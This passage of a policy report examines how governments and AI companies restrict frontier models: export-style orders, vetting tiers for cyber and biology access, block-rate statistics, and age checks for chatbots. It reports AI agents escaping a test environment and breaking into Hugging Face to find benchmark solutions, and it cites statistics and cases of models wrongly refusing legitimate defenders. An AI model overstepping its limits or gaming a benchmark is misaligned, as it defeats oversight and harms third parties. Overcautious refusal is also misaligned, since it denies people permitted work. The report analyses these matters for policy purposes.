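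These arguments for secrecy apply better to the test questions than to the rules, because publishing the length of a review or the criteria for choosing partners would not help anyone cheat on a test. The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified information need not be broadcast to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

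Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, as independent assessors. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

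The administration has sought other voluntary commitments. On 3 December, six companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What a workable order would need

The three American arrangements of 2026 left different gaps:

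| | Order on Fable and Mythos | Request on GPT-5.6 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | None | None | None, the threshold is classified |
| Notice | Hours at most, by the government's account | Talks for about a month | Developers can ask whether a model is covered |
| People excluded | All foreign nationals and anyone abroad, then everyone outside a list for Mythos | Everyone except about 20 companies | Everyone except the government, then everyone except trusted partners |
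| Test for lifting | None published | None published | Up to 30 days, with no stated outcome |
| Appeal | Lawsuit | None, formally voluntary | None, the order creates no enforceable rights |

Officials can publish what triggers a restriction without revealing how they test models. The encryption rules of the 1990s had serious faults, but a programmer could tell from them whether a 56-bit key needed a licence. For AI, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, recommends making the categories of dangerous capability public and keeping the tests classified. Training compute could serve as a first screen. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could write the technical parameters into a temporary category on its public control list, so that every developer would face the same rule.

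Advance notice is harder to reconcile with security. Michael defends export controls as a way to act urgently, and a month of consultation would be reckless if a jailbreak really gave attackers a powerful weapon. An emergency order could take effect immediately, with officials still required to give written reasons within days. It should also expire on a fixed date. De Mooy wants release to be the default when the time limit passes, unless the government can cite a legal authority and state its grounds for a longer restriction.

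Officials could use a severity scale to decide when to lift an order. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Officials could promise to restore access once independent testers score the remaining risk below a set level. Companies should not apply the scale alone, since they would profit from a low score.

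Proposals differ over whether the developer or the government should have to go to court. In September, senators from both parties discussed a bill that would let the government block an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. In October, Anthropic told California's governor that officials should have to ask a court to block a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* (2026). Delay would be less risky for the public under the senators' plan, because the model could stay off while a judge considered the case, whereas under Anthropic's it would probably stay available until the government had persuaded a judge. Customers also need to be able to go to court, because a developer that wants good relations with the government may prefer to negotiate, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did.

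## Vetting users for dangerous capabilities

In June, Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone because it could not tell which customers were foreign. Even a perfect nationality check would have been a crude filter, because nationality is a poor guide to what someone intends to do. AI companies also run trusted access schemes, in which they assess applicants individually and give approved users capabilities that they block for everyone else. For decades, governments have vetted people who handle germs, explosives and guns, and auditors have learned where such checks fail.

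### Licences for germs, DNA, explosives and guns

The US health and agriculture departments run the Federal Select Agent Program, which checks laboratories and their staff separately. A laboratory must show that it has a lawful purpose, suitable facilities and a security plan. Each worker who will have access gives fingerprints to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records for legal bars such as a serious conviction. The departments then decide, and approval lasts at most three years. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, must also judge whether each worker is trustworthy and keep watching for warning signs. Inspectors visit at least once every three years.

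In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the inspectors were not fully independent, because both departments had their own laboratories in the programme. It also found that inspections might not focus on the riskiest work. In 2015, investigators learned that an army site in Utah had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade. The site was registered and its staff had clearance, but their method of killing the spores was unreliable.

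Credential checks are weakest against insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had permission to handle anthrax and had worked with it for many years, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove the case.

Companies that make synthetic DNA do their own vetting. Since 2010, US government guidance has asked them to compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms, confirm who the customer is, and ask about the purpose if the sequence is worrying. The supplier decides whether to fill the order and keeps the records for eight years, but nobody routinely checks what the customer does with the DNA. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this screening by ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza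 virus from 38 suppliers. They disguised the orders with simple tricks and placed them in the name of an organisation that did no laboratory work, and 36 of the suppliers sent the pieces.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses businesses to handle explosives and runs background checks on the employees who will handle them. It inspects storage sites at least every three years, and businesses must report a theft or loss within 24 hours. In 2005 the Justice Department's inspector general found that gaps in the checks had let some barred people keep their access.

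Gun buyers get a much quicker check. Before a licensed dealer sells a gun, the FBI or a state agency searches records for anything that legally bars the purchase, usually within minutes. If the FBI hasn't decided after three business days, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale. Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way in 2015 and killed nine people in a Charleston church. The search also depends on other agencies to supply the records. In 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 2,502 military convictions and found that the services had not sent the FBI a final report on 31 per cent of them. After an approved sale, the FBI must destroy the buyer's details within 24 hours, and nobody monitors what the buyer does with the gun.

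An AI company that hosts its own model can observe every request a customer makes, while gun dealers and laboratory inspectors can't monitor use this closely. The company can therefore accept somewhat less certainty about a customer at the start if it monitors their requests well afterwards.

### From application to access

Suppose a firm of twelve people tests its clients' networks by trying to break into them, and wants to use Claude. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work because it is dual-use. Since 6 October 2026, the firm has been able to apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* take it through these steps:

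1. The firm proves its identity with its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying verifies their own. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
2. It proves its purpose. For the second tier, a testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.
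3. It attests that it meets the security requirements. These include logins that resist phishing, devices under the firm's control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff.
4. Anthropic assigns a tier. If the firm qualifies only for a lower one, it gets that while the review of the rest continues.
5. Anthropic keeps the firm's data to look for misuse. By default, staff can review conversations that an automated system has flagged.
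6. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to work for clients, and its staff must review everything clients receive. Clients may not prompt the model themselves.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
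| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

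Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos, move into the top tier. They don't need new approval for models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Red adds models trained specifically for hacking. Under OpenAI's published rules, individuals can apply only for Blue, and buying other services does not guarantee access to either tier. Reviewers consider an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval beyond Red. OpenAI released it to selected Red customers on 5 November and gave it a cybersecurity rating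 of "Critical", up from "High" for its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Schemes for biologists are newer and narrower. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable would continue to block professional questions on biology and drug development. It also said that a scheme for vetted life scientists, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants. IntuitionLabs reported that the scheme was still invitation-only in September, but researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for cybersecurity work does not relax the biology safeguards. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions with service agreements, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

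### What approval unlocks

Anthropic measured the effect of its tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times at each level, as Help Net Security reports:

| Level | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
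| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The 16 remaining trials at the Red Team level failed, but none was blocked. With no safeguards, the model succeeded in 67.6 per cent of trials, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), compared with 68 per cent for Red Team users. This second tier still blocks some uses, such as deploying ransomware, but on these challenges it was equivalent to no protection.

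The blocks clearly distinguish between the tiers, but it is less certain how well they would stop someone determined to get round them. Zero successes in 50 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 6 per cent, and these trials were five attempts at each of ten challenges, which provide less information than 50 different challenges would. A real attacker might also split an operation into innocent-looking requests.

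The test covered the safeguards but not the vetting, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic would approve a criminal with a forged client reference, or refuse an honest researcher with an unusual career. To find out, testers would have to apply under false pretences, as the MIT researchers did with DNA suppliers.

Both error rates matter because nearly all applicants are probably honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 10 are criminals and the rest are defenders. A check that stops nine of the criminals but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the defenders would turn away about 500 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the criminal it missed could do.

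OpenAI found an even sharper jump between its tiers when it measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into an attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of these requests with normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, complied with 95.0 per cent. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses most such requests, so OpenAI had to train a version that would accept them.

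At both companies, then, only the second tier gives users serious offensive help. A criminal who got into the first tier would gain much less, although four successes in 50 trials are not negligible for someone who can keep trying. The companies sensibly ask for more evidence at the second tier, but applicants themselves attest to most of the security controls on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's console enforces a few, such as the ban on long-lived access keys.

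### Legitimate users who are refused

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. When Hugging Face investigated, Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. The investigators turned to open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Even a two-day review is slow during a break-in, so organisations that might need emergency access have to apply beforehand.

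Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns vetted users that its safeguards may still block permitted work, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers say the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. That complaint is plausible, given how little Blue changed in OpenAI's own measurements.

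Independent researchers are at a particular disadvantage because neither company lets individuals apply for its second tier, however good their record. Many of them find flaws in their spare time for bug bounties. There is a reason to exclude them, since an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose. But the rules for small firms also exclude a new business with one gifted tester, while a mediocre firm with the right certificates can qualify.

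Defenders outside the United States have had some access. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them. But their access is less secure than that of American defenders. The US government helps to review every applicant for Anthropic's top tier, and when it first relaxed its order on Mythos in June, the partners it exempted were American. A foreign electricity company could pass every technical check and still lose access because of a dispute between governments.

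### Retained data

The 30-day retention of Fable users' data also applies to Mythos users by default. A security team's data may include details of unfixed flaws in its own network, so anyone who stole it would know where to attack. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises a different concern, that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to the government.

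Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep conversations in their own cloud storage while automated monitoring looks for misuse. The system entered public beta on 24 November and is meant to catch misuse spread over many requests, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). Until it is generally available, approved customers who were already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption. Monitoring is therefore weaker for some of the users who face the fewest blocks, although Anthropic presumably chose these customers carefully.

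### Stolen accounts, insiders and agents

A thief can avoid vetting by taking over the account of someone who has passed. If 1,000 organisations each filled the 75 places in Anthropic's second tier, thieves who took over one account in a thousand would get 75 accounts a year with almost no blocks on offensive work. Many of the rules therefore deal with logins. Since September, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use physical security keys, which a thief can't copy with a fake login page. Requests that a customer's software sends to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from approved network addresses, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

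None of this stops an approved employee with a grudge, who has a valid key and connects from an approved network. To catch an insider, the company has to notice that the work itself looks wrong. But an authorised test and a real attack can use the same commands, differing only in whether the target's owner agreed. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It could also ask users to prove they control the target machine by placing a code on it, as companies that issue security certificates do with websites. This would work for a firm's own servers but not for every test, since some clients want to find out whether their staff notice an intruder.

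AI agents complicate vetting further. A verified user can give an agent a goal and leave it to work for hours, so the agent chooses most of the actions on the account. Anthropic's limit of 75 users applies to people, each of whom could run several agents. Agents can also go beyond their instructions. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with reduced refusals. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were attempting. Vetting users would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in or the break-ins by Claude models.

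OpenAI has since tried to keep its models within set limits. One test leaves a vulnerable service within the model's reach but outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Cyber attacked the service in 5.51 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent. When the model also received safety instructions, it stayed within scope every time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). However, The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's training had included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so GPT-6 Cyber may stay within scope more reliably in situations that resemble that incident than in unfamiliar ones.

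OpenAI also encourages customers to use a mode with a separate check on risky actions before the agent takes them, and it monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions that exceed the user's authority. These measures address agents more directly than vetting does, but they can't enforce the correct limits if the user has misstated them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities with Mythos models between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high severity so far. The partners' figures come from only 33 reports, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

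Software makers had released just over 9,300 patches by early October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 7 per cent of the flaws found, though the count of patches may be incomplete. Until somebody fixes a flaw, an attacker with a similar model can find it too. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that the discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Wider access would probably add to the backlog unless software maintainers also get help fixing flaws.

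OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox that earlier rounds of AI testing had missed. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of which were previously unknown. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, according to The Vanguard USA.

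These results are strong evidence that the models are worth giving to defenders, but weaker evidence for vetting by application, because most of the finders were hand-picked partners or the companies' own staff. The schemes that now admit individuals within two days are too new to have a comparable record.

### Company discretion or a public licence

Selective access has given AI companies a say in which security firms succeed, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools, so they may have to decide whether a competitor gets their best model. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but reapplying to the same company does not replace an independent appeal.

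A public licensing body could search criminal records that a company can't see, and lying to it could be a crime. A refused applicant could appeal, as gun buyers and laboratory workers already can. One licence could also cover every developer, so someone OpenAI had banned for misuse could not simply apply to Anthropic under the same name.

The older schemes also give reason not to expect too much from the state. The gun checks failed when other agencies didn't send their records, and the pathogen inspectors were too close to some of the laboratories they inspected. A licensing office would struggle to keep its rules current when companies release new models every few months. A government could also use it for political ends, particularly against foreign applicants. Neither a company nor a licensing office can vet people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

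A public body and the companies could divide the work, much as the FBI and the two departments do for pathogens. The public body would check identities and criminal records, publish the criteria and hear appeals. The companies would judge technical competence and monitor use, since only they see the requests. The case for this is strongest where approval removes nearly all the blocks, as in Anthropic's second tier. In the first tier, where approval unlocks much less, a licence that took months to obtain would probably hinder defenders more than criminals.

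## Checking how old a user is

A chatbot company that checks every user's age needs methods that take seconds. These methods, known as age assurance, range from asking for a birthday to scanning a face. They differ in how much the company learns about its users and how often it gets their ages wrong.

### Six ways to check

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types in a date of birth. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, gave 16 as the minimum age for Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, but warned that users could easily enter a false age. An 8-year-old who claims to be 13 will also appear to be 18 five years later, when they are really 13.

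In an identity document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery, reads the date of birth and compares the portrait with a live selfie, so that a child can't simply use a parent's passport. Chatbot companies usually hire a contractor for this. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that its contractor, Persona, deletes the document or selfie within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or a predicted age.

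Face-based estimation needs no document. POST, the research office of the UK Parliament, describes three steps: a camera captures the face, software converts the image into numbers, and a model trained on faces of known ages estimates the person's age. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't compare the face with a database, so the company can delete the picture immediately. Most vendors in Australia's national trial of age assurance said they deleted it immediately. But the trial found some providers building tools that would let police or coroners retrace a person's check. Biometric Update reported this as a privacy risk because the providers would have to keep more data.

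Companies can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI's estimate is based on how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how they use the account over time and what age they gave. Character.AI built a tool that analyses users' chats, according to Futurism. Inference takes no effort from the user and can improve with more data, but it works poorly on new accounts and can involve using private conversations to estimate a person's age.

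A phone or app store may already have the user's age, for example because a parent entered it when setting up a child's phone. An app can request an age bracket from Apple's operating system, and the family decides whether to share it. A child who borrows a parent's phone will look like an adult to the app, and a chatbot opened in a web browser may receive no age information.

The most private method is a cryptographic token, which proves an age without revealing a name:

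1. An issuer, such as a bank or government agency, checks the person's age once and places a digitally signed statement on their phone that the holder is over 18.
2. When the person opens a chatbot, the phone signs a random number from the company, as a chip does in a location check, and returns it with the issuer's statement.
3. The company checks both signatures and learns that the user is over 18.

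The issuer takes no part in the last two steps, so it doesn't learn which services the person visits. But if the phone showed the same statement everywhere, websites could compare their records and track the person. Issuers can prevent this by supplying a batch of statements that each work once. Alternatively, the phone can use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves to the website that the phone holds a valid statement without showing it. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes vendors that already offer one-time, reusable and device-bound tokens. The drawback of this privacy is that a website that can't link its visitors won't detect an adult selling proofs of age to a thousand teenagers.

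| Method | What the service learns | What someone stores | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A claimed date of birth | The claimed date | Children who answer honestly |
| Identity document | Often only a date of birth, if a contractor does the check | Images of the document and face, for days or longer | People without valid documents, including many teenagers and new migrants |
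| Face-based estimation | An estimated age, or a yes or no | Often nothing afterwards | Adults who look young, people without a working camera |
| Behaviour | A predicted age | Usage records and the prediction | Adults whose habits resemble a teenager's |
| Phone or app store | An age bracket | The birthday, held by the phone company | People whose device sends no signal, if the service requires one |
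| Token | Whether the user is over the limit | The issuer's record of the original check | People without a smartphone or the documents to get a token |

### What a 5 per cent error rate means

Small error rates affect many people when a service is large. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its age check is wrong about 5 per cent of each group. It would challenge 5 million adults and let 500,000 minors pass. It would correctly flag the other 9.5 million minors, so the share of adults among the people it flagged would be

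5 / (5 + 9.5) ≈ 0.34

or about a third. The share depends heavily on who uses the service. If a chatbot for office work had the same number of adults but only 1 million minors, 84 per cent of the people it flagged would be adults, though the check itself would be no less accurate. A company therefore can't describe its age check with a single accuracy figure. It has to report how many minors pass, how many adults it challenges and how many of each use the service.

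### How accurate face scans are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the most detailed public tests of software that estimates age from faces. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) used about 11 million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. On a set of visa photos that NIST had also used in 2014, the best algorithm's average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014.

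Age estimates are still rough near the legal age. POST cites British government guidance that puts the average error of the best systems at around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. Yoti, a leading British supplier, reports an average error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. Even with that smaller error, many 17-year-olds would be classified as adults.

Australia tested age-checking technology before it banned social media accounts for children under 16. The Australian Government said the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and found age assurance effective. The results for face scans were less encouraging. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports more than 27,000 face tests, most of them with school students. The table shows the share of people at each true age whom the systems accepted as 16 or over.

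| True age | Accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

The systems let in almost three quarters of the 15-year-olds and refused one in seven of the 16-year-olds. These figures are averages for six vendors; the testers excluded two others that performed consistently badly. The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British company that ran the trial, makes its money by certifying such products, but it published the figures and warned against using face scans to enforce an exact age. Individual errors could be much larger than the average. RNZ (2025) spoke to a 17-year-old whose age one tool had estimated as 13.

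### Buffer ages

British shops have long dealt with uncertainty about customers' ages by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification when they buy alcohol, even though the legal age is 18. Websites can use a similar buffer age, letting in people whose estimated age is above it and requiring everyone else to prove their age in another way.

Hanaoka and colleagues measured how the choice of buffer affects both kinds of error. The table applies their August 2025 results for two algorithms, one from the software company Regula and one from Yoti, to the imaginary chatbot with 100 million adults and 10 million minors.

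| Buffer age | Minors who pass, Regula | Adults challenged, Regula | Minors who pass, Yoti | Adults challenged, Yoti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 210,000 | 6.9 million | 480,000 | 5.3 million |
| 25 | 30,000 | 12.6 million | 160,000 | 9.2 million |
| 28 | 10,000 | 19.0 million | 40,000 | 15.2 million |
| 31 | 10,000 | 25.5 million | 10,000 | 21.6 million |

With a buffer of 22, Yoti's algorithm has error rates close to the example's 5 per cent each way. Raising the buffer to 25 lets two thirds fewer minors pass but challenges almost 4 million more adults. With Regula's algorithm, raising the buffer from 28 to 31 challenges another 6.5 million adults without visibly changing the number of minors who pass.

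The numbers for a chatbot would probably be worse. The photos came from immigration offices, where staff control the lighting and pose, and the calculation gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, whereas chatbot users are often young. A buffer mostly burdens young adults. With the threshold set at 25, Regula's algorithm stopped all but 2.4 per cent of 17-year-olds, but it also stopped 96 per cent of 18-year-olds and 88 per cent of 20-year-olds, who would then have to show a document as well.

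The choice of algorithm matters as much as the buffer. With a buffer of 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9 per cent for the best of 33 algorithms to 52 per cent for the worst. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest rate for minors in the equivalent test in May 2026 was 1.7 per cent, with a margin of one percentage point. The rate varies with the minors' ages and the kind of photo, so this is not necessarily a decline from the results above.

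A teenager could also try several times. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on a one-minute phone video of one man and found that the estimates shifted as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. If a 17-year-old had a 2.4 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts would be 22 per cent. Attempts are not independent, however, because some people consistently look older than they are. When NIST tested the algorithms on years of daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, most overestimated his age year after year. A service should limit retries, but this won't help an adult whom the software always estimates to be 16.

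### Errors by sex, origin and skin tone

Most of the algorithms NIST tested let more girls than boys pass as adults, though a few made more mistakes with boys. With the threshold age set at 25, Yoti's algorithm accepted 12 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia and 2 per cent of boys the same age born there. Regula's accepted 7 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with 0.3 per cent of the boys born there and 2 per cent of girls born in Eastern Europe. Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

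NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and doesn't measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that skin tone is hard to recover from photos, and that software may also respond to jaw shape or cheekbone height.

In the Australian trial, the average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for people with the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged this acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a test for discrimination in American hiring, because no group's error was more than 25 per cent above the average for the three groups. This is a weak test of an age limit because an average error counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so it can't show whether more dark-skinned children pass or more dark-skinned adults have to show a passport. The Guardian reanalysed the data and found that the software was less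 accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial's own report acknowledges that it tested too few Indigenous people.

Errors are more serious when there is no buffer and no easy appeal. The British government plans to use software from the German company Cognitec to help judge whether asylum seekers are children. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* found from NIST's data that the software mistook more than two thirds of 16-year-olds in American border photos for adults. Across all four sets of photos, it made this mistake for more than half of West African 16-year-olds and less than a quarter of Eastern European ones. But how an organisation uses the software can matter more than which company it buys from. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results,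 a Cognitec algorithm with a buffer of 25 passed only 1.6 per cent of 16-year-olds in the better photos from immigration offices.

The gaps are narrowing in newer algorithms. In February 2026, an algorithm from the American company ROC achieved an average error of 2.5 years for women and girls from South Asia, the lowest so far, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

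### Age checks at OpenAI and Character.AI

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users on its consumer plans. If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, or has too little information to tell, OpenAI applies its settings for teenagers, which restrict sexual and violent content, among other things. Adults wrongly given these settings can restore full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity verification company.

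OpenAI's system soon put some adults in the teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many objected more to giving up further personal details because of the system's mistake than to the extra step. YouTube had a similar problem when it introduced age prediction, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). Such complaints show that errors happen but not how often. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, 1.2 million of the 10 million minors in the example would pass as adults.

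OpenAI updates its age predictions, so it can later move a teenager it first classified as an adult into the restricted version. But it stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified them, so a 15-year-old whose older brother takes the selfie would escape all later predictions. OpenAI could close this gap by continuing to predict verified users' ages, but adults who verified because they didn't want OpenAI to guess their age would lose that choice.

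Character.AI went further. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit as the date approached, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, but that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages.

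Character.AI's tool judges age from a user's chats, so a teenager who passes as an adult gives it more evidence by continuing to chat, and the company may catch the mistake. If the tool wrongly cuts off an adult, that person can't produce any more chats and has to prove their age another way.

### Circumvention in Britain and Australia

When Britain extended compulsory age checks to a wide range of websites in July 2025, many people started using virtual private networks (VPNs) to disguise their location. Proton, a Swiss provider, said its hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400 per cent. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated that daily VPN users in Britain rose from about 650,000 before the change to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November. These totals don't separate children from adults. Some of the users were surely children, but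 many were probably adults who didn't want to give pornography sites their identity documents.

Other users fooled the check itself. Within days, some got past the face scan on Discord, a chat platform, by pointing their camera at a realistic character in the video game *Death Stranding* and making the character change expression. NIST's accuracy figures don't measure how well face scans resist such tricks, because NIST tests ordinary photos and excludes disguises and fake images.

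In Australia, social media companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026, a month after the ban on accounts for under-16s took effect. This number is evidence that companies acted on the ban, but it doesn't measure how many children stayed off social media. One child may have had several accounts, and can open a new one by giving a false birthday or using an older friend's face to pass a face scan.

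A VPN works best against a check that a website applies only to visitors from one country. It does little against a system like OpenAI's, which estimates a user's age from how they use their account. But such a system can't stop a teenager from using a different chatbot, including an open-weight model that runs on a home computer with no age check.

### Leaked documents

In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers had reached the systems of a customer service contractor and may have obtained photos of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Many of them had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age. Errors in a low-cost first check therefore also expose people to the risk of data breaches, because those it misjudges have to hand over the most sensitive evidence.

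Three months earlier, hackers had obtained about 13,000 selfies and identity documents from Tea, an app on which women share information about men they date. Tea had collected the pictures to verify its users and had promised to delete them.

Deleting documents promptly considerably limits the damage from a break-in. Suppose the 5 million adults challenged in the example each send in a document at some point during a year. A thief who breaks in will find about 96,000 documents if the contractor deletes each one after seven days, and up to 5 million if it keeps them all. This works only if the contractor does delete the files, including the copies that users attach to complaints, and users have no way to check. With a token, the chatbot company never receives a document, although the issuer still has to protect its own records.

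### A test purchase for chatbots

Regulators test a tobacco shop by sending in a teenager to buy cigarettes, not by measuring how well its staff can guess ages from photos. Since the 1990s, a US law has required every state to make unannounced visits to a random sample of tobacco shops with underage testers. The average share of shops that sold to them fell from 40 per cent in 1997 to 8.5 per cent in 2011. The visits measure what happens at the counter, including whether a busy cashier checks age. But the testers typically carry no false documents, and the visits can't measure how many teenagers get cigarettes from older friends.

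The Australian trial also used mystery shoppers, but to test vendors' technology rather than the compliance of a particular service. An audit of a chatbot could work as follows:

1. Auditors recruit testers of every age from 13 to 17, with their parents' consent, and a group of adults of different ages and skin tones.
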